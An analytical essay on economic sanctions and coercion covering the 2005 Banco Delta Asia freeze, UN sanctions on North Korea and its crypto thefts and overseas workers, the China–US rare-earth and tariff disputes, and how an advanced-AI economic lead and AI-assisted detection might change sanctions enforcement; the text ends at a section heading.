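In September 2005 the United States accused Banco Delta Asia, a bank with eight branches in the Chinese territory of Macau, of laundering money for North Korea. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Designates Banco Delta Asia as Primary Money Laundering Concern* describes more than 20 years of business with North Korean agencies and front companies, including help circulating counterfeit dollars. The Treasury had only proposed a rule against the bank, but depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Macau's authorities then took over the bank and froze 52 accounts linked to North Korea, which held about $25 million, according to *In the News*, a 2007 briefing by the National Committee on North Korea.

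Other banks were frightened, and by April 2006 at least two dozen financial institutions had restricted or ended their dealings with North Korea, by the Treasury's count. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Finalizes Rule Against Banco Delta Asia*, the ban on correspondent accounts for Banco Delta Asia became final only in March 2007, so most of the damage came before any rule was binding.

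North Korea reacted as if it had lost far more than $25 million. It boycotted the six-party talks on its nuclear programme with the United States, China, Japan, Russia and South Korea. The Los Angeles Times (2007) reported that North Korea stayed away for more than a year while rapidly developing its weapons. It tested its first nuclear device in October 2006.

American negotiators agreed in January 2007 to let the money go back. On February 13 North Korea promised to shut and seal its plutonium reactor at Yongbyon within 60 days in return for 50,000 tons of heavy fuel oil. According to the Arms Control Association, North Korea could receive up to 950,000 tons more, or equivalent aid, for declaring all its nuclear programmes and disabling its facilities. Washington also promised to settle the bank dispute within 30 days. Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report Tuesday, February 13, 2007*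 (2007) calls this a concession, because American officials had until then treated the bank as a matter for law enforcement.

Returning the money was harder than freezing it. In March the two governments agreed on a transfer to a North Korean account in Beijing, but the Treasury kept its rule against Banco Delta Asia, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Statement by DAS Glaser on the Disposition of DPRK-Related Funds*. No commercial bank would accept the funds. American officials said North Korea could collect the money in person, but it insisted on a bank transfer, which most analysts read as an attempt to rejoin the international system. In June the Federal Reserve Bank of New York took the money and sent it through Russia's central bank and a Russian commercial bank. Iran had a similar problem in 2016, when banks stayed away after the sanctions had formally ended.

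### What the 2007 deal bought

North Korea shut the reactor in July 2007. In June 2008 it handed over its declaration, almost six months late, and demolished the reactor's cooling tower the next day, according to NTI's *Obama's North Korea Policy*. The United States took North Korea off the list of state sponsors of terrorism that October. The political bargain ended in April 2009, when North Korea left the talks and said it would restart Yongbyon. It tested a second nuclear device in May and admitted in June that it was enriching uranium, which gave it another route to a bomb.

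The reactor stayed idle after the bargain ended, and North Korea did not announce a restart until April 2013. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons* estimates that the reactor could make about one bomb's worth of plutonium a year, so the shutdown kept North Korea from making perhaps six bombs' worth. North Korea could replace some of that plutonium with enriched uranium.

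The freeze deserves only part of the credit. At roughly $350 a ton, a million tons of fuel oil was worth $350 million, or fourteen times the frozen money. The freeze gave Washington something to trade, but North Korea cited the dispute as its reason for boycotting the talks, and it carried out its first nuclear test during the boycott. Bruce Klingner of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, objected in *Banking Transfer Plays to North Korean Demands* (2007) that linking the bank to the talks had undermined American diplomacy and set a dangerous precedent. A defender of the freeze could reply that North Korea might have found another reason to delay.

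### The UN sanctions of 2016 and 2017

After further nuclear and missile tests, the UN Security Council adopted five resolutions in 2016 and 2017 that went far beyond finance. They banned North Korea's main exports, including coal, iron ore, seafood and textiles, capped its oil imports, and closed its bank branches and correspondent accounts abroad. In March 2017 SWIFT disconnected the last North Korean banks on its network. China and Russia voted for all five, and China, which handled about nine tenths of North Korea's trade, initially enforced many of the measures.

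North Korea publishes no national accounts. South Korea's central bank, the Bank of Korea, estimates the North's GDP from intelligence on harvests, mines and factories, and values the output at South Korean prices, so the growth figures below are approximate. The trade figures come mostly from partner countries' reports and exclude smuggling and arms deals.

| Year | Trade in goods | Change in GDP |
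|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $6.5 billion | +3.9% |
| 2017 | $5.6 billion | −3.5% |
| 2018 | $2.8 billion | −4.1% |
| 2019 | $3.2 billion | +0.4% |
| 2020 | $0.9 billion | −4.5% |
| 2021 | $0.7 billion | −0.1% |
| 2022 | $1.6 billion | −0.2% |
| 2023 | $2.8 billion | +3.1% |
| 2024 | $2.7 billion | +3.7% |

North Korea's exports fell from $2.8 billion in 2016 to $0.24 billion in 2018, a loss equal to roughly 8 percent of national income. GDP fell by about 7.5 percent over the same two years, more than twice the average loss that Hufbauer and colleagues found in successful sanctions cases. North Korea still imported $2.6 billion of goods in 2018, so it must have paid with savings, credit, aid or income that the trade figures miss.

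North Korea's trade collapsed in 2020 because the government closed the borders against the pandemic, and by 2021 trade was about a ninth of its 2016 level. A government that can isolate its people more than the Security Council did is unlikely to give up its most valued weapons to get the Council's sanctions lifted.

### The offer at Hanoi

The best evidence that the sanctions had bargaining value comes from the summit between Trump and Kim Jong Un in Hanoi in February 2019. North Korea's foreign minister said afterwards that his country had offered to permanently dismantle the plutonium and uranium plants at Yongbyon, under American inspection, in return for relief from the parts of the five resolutions that hurt the civilian economy. American officials replied that this would have lifted nearly all the sanctions that mattered, while North Korea kept its warheads, missiles and enrichment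 plants elsewhere. Trump refused, and the summit ended without a deal.

Kim had asked for relief from the trade bans in particular, which suggests that they hurt. Dismantling the plants would have been a larger step than the 2007 shutdown. A supporter of sanctions can therefore argue that the pressure produced a useful offer and that Washington asked for too much. But Trump's threats of war in 2017 may also have contributed to the offer, and so may Kim's confidence after testing missiles that could reach the United States. The offer also fell far short of disarmament, the purpose of the resolutions.

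North Korea's arsenal has grown greatly since the Macau episode. Arms Control Today's *Initial Pact Reached to End North Korean Nuclear Weapons Program* reports 2007 estimates of up to 11 weapons' worth of plutonium. Niksch's *North Korea’s Nuclear Weapons Development and Diplomacy* (2009) estimates enough for five to eight. In 2025 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that North Korea had about 50 assembled warheads. North Korea stepped up its weapons tests in 2026. Associated Press' *North Korea Denies Involvement in Binance Hack* (2026) describes this as a likely bid for leverage, since Trump wanted to revive diplomacy with Kim.

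### Workers, shells and soldiers

The Security Council ordered every country to send North Korean workers home by the end of 2019. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 were still abroad, and that they earned the state $450 million to $800 million in 2025. China hosted 20,000 to 70,000 of them and Russia 15,000 to 30,000. The North Korean government takes 80 to 90 percent of their wages.

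These figures are hard to reconcile. Workers in Russia earn about $7,500 a year on average, and workers in China generally earn less. Even at the Russian wage, the state's share would be between $210 million and $680 million. Computer specialists may account for the difference. They can earn up to $10,000 a month, and some use AI tools to get remote jobs under false names.

The monitoring team consists of eleven governments that oppose North Korea's weapons programme. It says it cannot verify every media report it uses. The team exists because Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN's panel of experts in March 2024, and the panel closed a month later, according to a statement by the governments carried by Tulsa Today. The panel had reported to the Security Council, where China and Russia sit. The new team can publish its findings, but neither country has to respond to them.

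Russia had become a customer by then. An earlier report by the same team, from May 2025, estimated that ships had carried up to 9 million artillery and rocket rounds from North Korea to Russia in 2024, and that more than 11,000 North Korean soldiers had gone to fight there. Nobody outside the two governments knows the price. At an assumed $300 a round, the ammunition alone would have been worth up to $2.7 billion, about as much as all of North Korea's recorded exports in 2016. Russia paid partly in kind, with air defence equipment and more than a million barrels of refined oil, at least twice the UN's annual limit.

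These sales may explain much of the growth in 2023 and 2024. They also show how sanctions on one country can weaken sanctions on another. Russia had voted to isolate North Korea, but it was short of shells and cut off from Western suppliers, so it had a reason to buy from North Korea and less standing with the West to lose by doing so.

### Theft from the financial system

In *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, TRM Labs, an American company that traces cryptocurrency, attributes 100 thefts since 2017 to North Korea. About $7.4 billion of the $12.8 billion was stolen in 2026, including $6.36 billion taken in a single theft on October 29 from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. In the previous nine years the thefts averaged about $600 million a year. Together with wages from abroad, that would have replaced a little under half of the exports North Korea lost.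 Stolen money is worth more to the state than the same amount earned from coal exports, because some of the coal revenue has to cover mines and miners.

The FBI announced that North Korea "was responsible" for the Binance theft, Radcliffe reports in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*. Kim Yo Jong, Kim Jong Un's sister and a senior party official, rejected the charge and accused the United States of "blindly linking" her country to cybercrime, according to Xinhua's *Senior DPRK official slams U.S. for defamation over Binance heist* (2026). Trump was less definite, telling reporters, "We don't know if it's North Korea." The attribution is probably right, since private tracing firms also point to North Korea, though these firms often work with American investigators. If it were wrong, TRM Labs' count for 2026 would fall to about $1 billion.

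By late November, token issuers had frozen about $2.85 billion, or 45 percent of the haul, according to The Straits Times' *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul*. *US authorities freeze billions in stolen Binance crypto* (Sinkewicz, 2026) credits American authorities with the freeze, while TRM Labs credits the issuers and the council that oversees one of the networks. Both may be right, because a government can request a freeze, but the issuer of a dollar token has to carry it out.

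A court in Abu Dhabi has ordered a worldwide freeze of $6.5 billion, but somebody has to be able to carry it out, and Bitcoin has no issuer who could. The thieves still held about $2.35 billion on November 20 and had probably cashed out very little, according to the tracing firm Elliptic, quoted in The Block's *Binance hack laundering ramps up* (2026). Together, the frozen and unfrozen sums fall about $1.1 billion short of the original value, a gap that may partly reflect falling prices. More than $600 million had passed through THORChain, an exchange run by a scattered network of computers, which did not block the thieves despite the FBI's request. Some of that money may have passed through it more than once.

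North Korea cannot spend stolen tokens in Pyongyang until someone exchanges them for cash. According to 조 of Voice of America's Korean service, the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, found that the country relies on outside brokers and money launderers for this, most of them Chinese citizens. Cash often reaches North Korean-controlled accounts through cards from Chinese banks. The institute also named the Cambodian Huione Group. Cambodia's central bank has since put the group's payment company into liquidation.

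The institute concluded that by September 2025 North Korea had converted all the proceeds of its $1.5 billion theft from the Bybit exchange that February. At the same pace, converting the remaining Binance money would take about eleven months. If brokers kept a fifth of it, a figure made up for illustration, North Korea would receive about $1.9 billion. That is about 5 percent of its GDP, estimated from the Binance haul at roughly $38 billion.

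### What isolation did to the leader's power

The exposure formula implies that a leader supplying almost none of a target's finance can add almost nothing to the target's costs by withdrawing. In 2005 the United States could frighten two dozen institutions away from North Korea. Hardly any bank with dollar business now deals with the country openly, so the same threat would cut off little additional finance.

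Isolation also removed a reason not to steal. A state with reserves in New York and banks that need correspondents would risk losing those reserves and relationships if it robbed a large exchange. North Korea has almost nothing there to freeze, so for it the dollar system is mainly a target for theft. Stricter sanctions can make theft more attractive by closing off legal alternatives, though North Korea might have stolen anyway.

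China and Russia control what pressure remains on North Korea. If China closed the border, enforced the labour ban and moved against the brokers, North Korea's income would collapse. China has held back largely because it fears that the state would fall, which could bring refugees and an American ally to its border. Russia, which once voted for the sanctions, now buys North Korean shells. The United States can penalise Chinese banks that help North Korea, but the largest banks are the hardest to threaten, as with Iran's oil.

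### Why a small, closed state is an imperfect guide

North Korea's methods would not support a large economy. A theft of $6.3 billion equals about a sixth of North Korea's GDP but only a quarter of one percent of Russia's. The earnings of a hundred thousand workers abroad matter to a country with so little other foreign income, but they would add very little in one whose foreign trade runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

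North Koreans also had little to lose by the standards of an industrial society. The country went through a famine in the 1990s after Soviet support ended, and most households have no foreign savings or imported cars to give up. A government that depends on a prosperous middle class might yield to losses that Kim's government can ignore. Nuclear weapons are an old technology that a poor country can build over decades with smuggled parts. A state trying to keep up in advanced chips needs a steady supply of foreign equipment, so outsiders can hold it back more easily.

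Other differences make a large industrial state harder to coerce than North Korea. As in Russia's case, domestic industry and willing trading partners reduce the harm of being cut off. North Korea's leaders often point to Libya, whose ruler gave up his nuclear programme in 2003 and died in a revolt backed by NATO air strikes in 2011. A large state similarly fears giving up its means of defence. It can also withhold goods that the sanctioning countries need, whereas North Korea exports almost nothing they need.

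## Allowing for retaliation: the case of China

Russia, Iran and North Korea could do only limited economic harm in response to sanctions. Russia's main weapon was energy, Iran needed mines and missiles to raise the price of oil, and North Korea exported almost nothing that other countries needed. China makes close to 30 percent of the world's manufactured goods by value, compared with about 17 percent for the United States, so it could do great harm just by halting ordinary trade.

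In the earlier model, a trade cut-off put 15 units of pressure on the target and 3 on the country imposing it. The resulting concession was worth 6, half the difference. If the target retaliates and raises the pressure on that country to 11, the concession falls to 2, although the target suffers as much as before. The exposure formula does not capture this drop because it counts only the target's losses.

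### What each side could trap

China held $3.4 trillion of foreign exchange reserves at the end of October 2026, according to 刘's *10月末我国外汇储备规模为34052亿美元* (2026), a Xinhua report. China does not publish the currency mix. Brad Setser, a former US Treasury official, puts American assets at 50 to 55 percent of the reserves, according to UA.News' *China’s recorded US Treasury holdings fall to $591 billion*. That would be $1.7 trillion to $1.9 trillion.

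Reuters' *Foreign holdings of US Treasuries fall in September* puts China's holdings of US government bonds, as recorded in American data, at $563.9 billion, the lowest in more than 18 years. But the data often credit a bond to the country of the custodian that holds it, so China may own more. Belgium's holdings, which market analysts believe include Chinese accounts, rose by $17.4 billion in the month that China's fell by $27 billion, according to Mint's *Foreign Holdings of US Treasuries Decline by Most Since March*. Setser thinks custodians in Canada and Europe may hold up to $500 billion for China. Moving bonds to Brussels protects China only if Europe stays out of the dispute, and Russia's preparations before 2022 also depended on Europe staying out.

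| Position | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| China's foreign exchange reserves | $3.4 trillion | October 2026 |
| Chinese banks' assets abroad | $2.1 trillion | March 2026 |
| All Chinese assets abroad | $12.0 trillion | March 2026 |
| Chinese banks' liabilities to foreigners | $1.5 trillion | March 2026 |
| Foreign direct investment in China | $4.0 trillion | End of 2025 |
| All foreign assets in China | $8.0 trillion | March 2026 |

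The bank figures and national totals come from SAFE (2026), China's foreign exchange regulator. The direct investment figure comes from Xinhua's *Overseas assets of Chinese business entities exceed 8 trln USD by 2025* (2026).

Dollars made up 36 percent of Chinese banks' foreign liabilities at the end of 2021, or about $565 billion, according to Xinhua (2022). If that share were unchanged in March 2026, the dollar liabilities would be about $535 billion. The banks own $727 billion more in foreign currency abroad than they owe, so they could normally repay these debts without help. A freeze would prevent them from repaying, and their foreign lenders would then share the loss.

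China has more assets abroad than foreigners have in China, but the totals exaggerate what either side could seize from the other. Some Chinese assets are in countries that would not join the sanctions. Much of the foreign investment in China arrives through Hong Kong, and some of that money originally came from China.

### The cost of a full cut-off

*Sanctioning China in a Taiwan crisis*, a 2023 study by the Atlantic Council and the research firm Rhodium Group, estimates how much business would be at risk if the G7 imposed sanctions in a crisis short of war. In its most severe financial scenario, the G7 freezes the assets of China's central bank, its finance ministry and its four largest banks, and cuts them off from SWIFT. The four banks hold a third of all Chinese banking assets.

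China's foreign trade was worth $6.8 trillion a year, and income payments and investment flows added about $1.1 trillion. Chinese banks do not systematically report how much of this each handles, so the study assumes that the four banks' share of the payments equals their share of the banking sector's foreign assets. The four banks held about $586 billion of the sector's $1.5 trillion, or 39 percent. That share of the $7.9 trillion total is about $3.1 trillion, in line with the study's published figure of approximately $3 trillion. The frozen reserves would be in addition to this.

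The study calls its figure a likely undercount, but it may be too high in one respect, because Chinese firms already settled 23 percent of their trade in yuan and some of those payments might continue. Excluding yuan payments lowers the total to about $2.5 trillion. The figure also covers a full year of payments at risk, and the actual loss would depend on how long the disruption lasted. If other banks could take over the business after three months, the sanctions would have blocked or delayed about $0.8 trillion.

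A freeze would also make dollars scarce in China and push down the yuan. Beijing could slow the fall with capital controls, which it already has. The study predicts that China would avoid a balance of payments crisis, because it sells more abroad than it buys and dollars would flow in again once unsanctioned banks took over. Russia's trade surplus helped the rouble recover in much the same way. A cheaper yuan would make Chinese exports more competitive, which would pass some of the damage on to rival exporters. The US Federal Reserve would have to lend dollars to other central banks to prevent a shortage, and some of those dollars would end up in China.

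Sanctions on small Chinese banks avoid the costs of retaliation but achieve little. The United States cut off the Bank of Kunlun from its financial system in 2012 over Iran, and the Bank of Dandong in 2017 over North Korea. Dandong had handled only $844 million of cross-border transactions in 2016. Both banks kept their links to other Chinese banks, which let them go on serving sanctioned customers.

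Trade bans would be costly for both sides too. The study looks at five industries linked to China's military, including chemicals and electronics. The G7 supplies $153 billion of what they use and buys $225 billion of what they make, so China would lose only about one and a half times as much as the G7. The study suggests looking for products where the dependence is more one-sided, such as aircraft engines. China's C919 airliner relies on foreign engines, and only 14 of its 82 main suppliers are Chinese. Even there, sanctions that stopped $2.2 billion of aerospace exports could lead China to block another $33 billion.

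Wright, Kratz and colleagues (2024), in *Retaliation and resistance*, estimated what China could do in response to the most severe sanctions. Both sides' measures combined would put $358 billion of annual G7 exports and at least $460 billion of G7 direct investment at risk. The G7 also depends on $477 billion of Chinese goods that Beijing could withhold. China would suffer too, since nearly 45 million Chinese jobs depend on demand from the G7. Wright and colleagues therefore expect Beijing to avoid matching every sanction and to restrict a few goods that are hard to replace, such as rare earths and ingredients for medicines. They also expect it to spare some G7 members to divide the group.

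### CIPS and the reach of the yuan

A Chinese firm shut out of the dollar system could ask its customers to pay in yuan. Since 2015 China has had its own system for settling cross-border yuan payments, the Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS). Suppose a Chinese steelmaker buys ore from a Brazilian mine. The steelmaker's bank, a direct participant with an account in CIPS, pays another direct participant, which credits the mine's bank in Brazil without involving an American bank. The Brazilian bank is an indirect participant and needs no account of its own in CIPS.

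At the end of 2025 CIPS had 193 direct and 1,573 indirect participants in 124 countries and regions, according to China Daily. It started with 19 and 176. The system settled 175 trillion yuan ($24 trillion) in 2024, 43 percent more than in 2023 (FXC Intelligence (2025)). That is about $100 billion per working day, a twentieth of what CHIPS settles in dollars. The average payment was about $3 million.

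CIPS has its own messaging service, but many indirect participants still send their instructions over SWIFT. If the EU ordered SWIFT to drop Chinese banks, these participants would have to switch to another channel, which would take time. Until they did, the American and European authorities with access to SWIFT data could still see many of the payments. CIPS also offers no legal protection to the bank at the other end of a payment. A German bank that paid a sanctioned Chinese bank through CIPS would break EU law, just as it would if it paid in euros.

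China's capital controls make the yuan less useful outside China. A foreign company that earns yuan can easily spend them on Chinese goods, but it may have trouble investing them or taking its money out of China. In mid-2025 foreigners held 10.4 trillion yuan (about $1.5 trillion) of Chinese stocks, bonds, loans and deposits, according to the People's Bank of China. By comparison, foreigners have $9.2 trillion in US government bonds alone.

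China's trade surplus is another obstacle to trading in yuan. Because the rest of the world buys more from China than it sells there, it cannot earn enough yuan to pay for all its purchases and has to borrow the difference. Lifting capital controls would make borrowing easier, but it would also let Chinese savers take their money abroad. In a freeze, Beijing would need the controls to stop them.

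### The exchange of pressure in 2025

Rare earths are 17 metals that manufacturers use in small amounts, often in powerful magnets for cars and weapons. China mined 60 percent of the rare earths used in magnets in 2024 and refined 91 percent, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026).

In early April 2025 President Trump announced tariffs on most of America's trading partners. China responded with tariffs and began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. By mid-April the American tariff on most Chinese goods had reached 145 percent, and the Chinese tariff on most American goods had reached 125 percent. Both countries cut their tariffs in May, but China kept the licensing rules. Within weeks of taking effect, the rules had caused shortages, and carmakers had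 to pause production at some plants (Jackson 2025, *US gets rare earth reprieve from China, but not rollback*, Reuters).

On October 9 Beijing extended the controls to more materials and added battery technology and industrial diamonds. Some buyers reacted before the new rules took effect; Reliance Industries in India, for example, rushed its battery equipment out of China. Trump threatened a further 100 percent tariff, and on October 30 he and President Xi Jinping agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea. The table is based mainly on the White House's account of the deal in Hindustan Times' *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, US chip firm probes* (2025).

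| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended or dropped | The threatened 100 percent tariff, some existing tariffs and a recent extension of its curbs on Chinese companies | The October controls, and investigations of American chip companies |
| Reduced or promised | A cut from 20 to 10 percent in the tariff over fentanyl | Easier licences for rare earths, and purchases of at least 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year for three years |
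| Kept | Most controls on advanced chips | Licensing for the seven rare earths |

The White House said the new licences would in effect remove the April controls, but Semafor's *Trump-Xi trade deal brings rare earths reprieve* (2025) saw the deal as a sign that China meant to keep them as a bargaining chip. More than a year later, rare-earth shipments were still far below their pre-dispute level, according to a Reuters analysis in Digi24's *Dincolo de strălucirea summitului*.

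### The truce in late 2026

The one-year truce was due to expire on November 10, 2026. The day before, China extended its pause on the October 2025 controls, but only until January 10, 2027, according to Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). It also kept a 24 percent tariff on American goods suspended while charging 10 percent. The United States held off on penalties against China's shipping industry and renewed 178 tariff exemptions.

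In December 2024, after President Biden tightened controls on chip technology, China imposed a separate ban on exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. On November 24 it extended the suspension of this ban until January 27, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Exporters still need licences, and they may not sell to the American military.

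The United States became tougher in the same weeks. It tightened its chip controls shortly before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on November 19, and on November 25 it announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods. China said it reserved the right to respond.

### Whether the metals proved stronger than money

China's rare-earth controls won a suspension of American restrictions within seven months, while financial sanctions on Russia have won nothing important since 2022. Much of the difference comes from how hard the lost input is to replace. Some car plants stopped for lack of magnets, because a car without a working motor or sensor cannot be sold. The exposure formula predicts almost no harm from this loss, since magnets, like the factory sensor in the earlier example, are a tiny part of a carmaker's costs. New mines and refineries take years to build, whereas Russian and Chinese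 traders found new ways to pay each other within months.

But the American concessions were small. Each side mostly gave up measures it had imposed or threatened during the dispute, much as Iran offered to reopen a strait it had closed. China's controls did not make the United States abandon its limits on advanced chips, which matter far more to China than soybeans do to the United States. Pape would exclude the episode as a trade dispute.

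Analysts disagree about who has had the advantage since then. Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group says that China has gained room on Taiwan and an easing of the technology embargo, while the United States has gained nothing. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks that China needs to stop a spiral of American export controls and that reimposing the rare-earth controls would destroy the truce (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). The November extensions fit her account better, since China prolonged its suspensions while Washington was adding restrictions. The extensions may also have been meant to gain time before the January deadlines.

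The episode is also a poor comparison between withholding metals and imposing financial sanctions, because the United States relied mainly on tariffs. It did not cut off any large Chinese bank, either then or over the banks' dealings with Russia and Iran. Doing so would probably damage China far more than the loss of magnets damaged the United States, but it would also damage the rest of the world, which makes the threat hard to believe in an ordinary dispute. The threat would be easier to believe if China invaded Taiwan, because the G7 would then weigh the damage from sanctions against the damage from a war.

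Both sides are trying to depend less on each other. Wright and colleagues expect that Western efforts to find other suppliers will reduce China's power to retaliate over about five years, while the growth of China's yuan networks makes the country harder to sanction. The United States could threaten China more freely once it had its own supply of magnets, if Chinese trade still needed dollars by then.

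## Applying the record to a leader with advanced AI

Financial pressure on Russia, Iran and North Korea fell short partly because other countries kept trading with them, and partly because their governments valued a war or a weapon above sanctions relief. The United States also avoided measures that would have hurt its own economy. A country with far better AI might not face the same limits. Tom Davidson develops an economic version of this idea in detail in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he calls speculative.

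### How one country could outgrow the rest

Countries have doubled their output about every 30 years in recent history. If they all grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes stay the same. Davidson expects this to change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he takes to include the automation of both mental and physical work. A country could then build its own workers, which would add to its output. In the simplest version of his model, a country's growth rate is proportional to its size, so an economy of 150 grows one and a half times as fast as an economy of 100 and pulls further ahead every year.

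Accelerating growth could turn a modest lead into an enormous one. At 3 percent growth, a country whose economy is 50 percent larger than its rival's is about 14 years ahead. If both follow the same accelerating path, 14 years apart, the gap amounts to seven doublings once output doubles every two years. The leader's economy is then 128 times as large. Davidson notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

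Trade makes the leader's task harder, because countries that trade with each other grow as a bloc. The leader or its bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to begin with. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would produce about 72 percent of world output. Davidson also says that the United States and its allies already produce more than half, but the shares he lists add up to only 50.5 percent, so the bloc would lose its majority without Australia.

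No country makes everything it needs, so a leader that cut off trade would suffer too. Davidson imagines everyone's output falling to a third. The leader's share of world output would stay the same, and an economy that doubled every year would make up the loss in about 19 months.

He takes copying much more seriously as an objection. If American companies sell access to their AI, foreign rivals can train their own models on its output, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart. Washington would have to ban many profitable sales to prevent this. Most of the world's workers and factories are also outside the United States, so Davidson expects American AI to direct German workers in German factories, and those factories would make the new robots. He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, coordinated effort to stop copying.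 He thinks the most likely version is a bloc of the United States and its allies that extends today's controls on AI chips to shut out authoritarian states. Such a bloc could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming energy in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's output reaches the Earth.

Davidson deliberately leaves out whether other countries would use force to stop the leader, and readers of the essay have since argued about it. On one view, even a small country with a head start of some months could outgrow everyone else, as long as nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. An embargo might fail, depending on how much industry and raw material the leader needs before its robots can make the rest.

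Russia's trade survived a partial embargo because China and India gained from continuing to trade, and a leader with excellent AI to sell would probably have many more willing partners. Warships stopped nearly all of Iran's oil exports in 2026, but the income from oil already at sea could last for up to five months. If a leader in AI could hold out for that long, its economy would grow by a third in that time if it doubled every year, and 32-fold if it doubled every month. Rivals would probably do better to withhold an input that the leader could not quickly replace, as China did with rare earths, and to do so before the leader's growth sped up.

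### When a temporary lead lasts

In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), RAND economist Sytsma models when an early lead in AGI grows and when it fades. The model tracks the gaps between a leading and a following bloc in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much computing hardware they have. The follower closes the gaps by copying and investing. But the leader learns from wide use how to improve its AI, and better AI is used more widely.

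As long as hardware is plentiful and AI does not speed up its own improvement, the lead grows only if the product of the two feedbacks is greater than the product of the two rates at which the gaps close. In a scenario where progress stalls, Sytsma sets the feedbacks at 0.05 and 0.1 and both closing rates at 0.25. The products are 0.005 and 0.0625, so the lead fades. In another scenario, both feedbacks are 0.9 and both closing rates are 0.2. The products are 0.81 and 0.04, so the lead grows even though the follower copies quickly.

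Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, giving the leader a head start of 3 to 24 months. The follower caught up in about a fifth of them. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the rest, the gap was still widening after 20 years, but the leader was only about 30 percent richer on average.

The central question is whether better AI will speed up its own improvement, and Sytsma had to assume an answer to run the simulations. The range chosen for this effect makes it positive in five draws out of eight. The effect is present in 96 percent of the simulations that reached a hundredfold gap, and only about 80 of the roughly 1,500 simulations without it reached one. The results therefore do not mean that there is an even chance of a hundredfold gap.

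Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. A strong effort to deny the leader technology and hardware prevented the hundredfold gap in 93 percent of cases without self-improving AI, but in only 12 percent of cases with it. Keeping the leader out of third countries' markets prevented the gap in at most 19 percent and 1 percent of cases, respectively.

He stresses that a decisive economic advantage is "not a claim about coercive dominance". Sanctions provide some evidence on whether such an advantage brings the power to coerce, because very large gaps in total output already exist. By Davidson's round figures, the American economy is about ten times the size of Russia's and several hundred times the size of North Korea's, and neither country obeys Washington. The comparison is imperfect, because a leader with AGI would also be far ahead in technology,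 and Russia and North Korea can buy much of what they need from China.

### Finding front companies and hidden cargoes

Sanctions evaders depend on banks and shippers not noticing who is behind a payment or a cargo. Suppose a bank handles a million payments a day, of which 100 conceal a sanctioned party. Software that catches 90 percent of these, but wrongly flags one honest payment in a thousand, would flag 90 real cases along with about 1,000 false alarms. If better AI cut the false-alarm rate to one in ten thousand, there would be about 100 false alarms, and the bank could check every flagged payment.

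Governments already have more sightings of ships than they can easily use. According to gCaptain's *Sanctions, Seizures and the Limits of Maritime Visibility*, SynMax's ship-tracking platform, Theia, recorded more than 35 million vessel detections in two years, or about 48,000 a day. An analyst still has to work out what each one means. AI could do much of that work, but little public evidence shows how much extra enforcement it has produced.

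Perfect detection would help most where evaders use firms that the leader can punish, as with the Western-linked tankers that carry Russian oil above the price cap. Based on the estimate for August 2026, full compliance with the cap would cost Russia about €20 billion a year compared with no compliance, or roughly 1 percent of its national income. This overstates what better detection could add, because Russia would move some of the oil to other tankers.

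Detection adds nothing when the ships involved are already known. Brookings' *The fading efficacy of US shadow fleet sanctions* tracks the Russian oil carried by tankers on the American blacklist. Volumes fell from 35 million barrels a month in 2023 and 2024 to 7 million in 2025, after the Biden administration, in its last days, listed most of the ships. By July 2026 volumes were rising again, although the ships were still on the list. Brookings blames the Trump administration for failing to penalise firms that dealt with those ships. The oil shortage caused by the war with Iran may explain part of the rise, since it gave buyers a stronger reason to take the risk.

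Even when the volume dropped in 2025, most of that oil moved to other ships. The drop of 28 million barrels a month equaled about a fifth of Russia's crude exports, but those exports fell by only 6 percent in the year to February 2026.

Sanctions evaders also use AI. The American law firm Holland & Knight (2026) summarises US regulators' warnings about evasion schemes that involve AI tools, stolen identities and fraudulent online personas. North Korea's IT workers are the best-known example. IC3's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), published on an FBI website on behalf of several governments, tells employers to look for video feeds that seem artificial and warns that the workers can use language models to write convincing profiles in languages they barely know. According to BISI's *Coding for Mass Destruction*, North Koreans used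 Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, to create false identities for job applications to large American companies.

AI has not clearly raised North Korean IT workers' income. CSIS's *Hidden Enablers* cites a UN estimate of up to $600 million a year, while Baker McKenzie's *Multiple Governments Issue Joint Alert on North Korean IT Workers* cites a US Treasury figure of nearly $800 million for 2024. The UN and the Treasury may have counted differently.

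Governments sometimes help others evade sanctions. Russia issued about 36,000 education visas to North Koreans in 2025, according to an analysis by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reported by 조 of Voice of America's Korean service. The institute says that Russia registered workers as students to get around the UN ban on hiring them. Better software could identify every one of these workers, but sending them home would still depend on Russia.

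Supporters of AI enforcement can reply that good evidence makes it easier to threaten third countries. The United States risks much less by penalising one refinery than by penalising a whole banking system. The Treasury sanctioned a Chinese refiner, Shandong Shengxing Chemical, for buying more than $1 billion of Iranian oil, and named three tankers that had carried it. If AI made such cases routine, small refiners would face a much greater risk of sanctions. The large Chinese banks would remain a problem, because the United States already knows who they are and has spared them for fear of the consequences.

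### A larger share of world output

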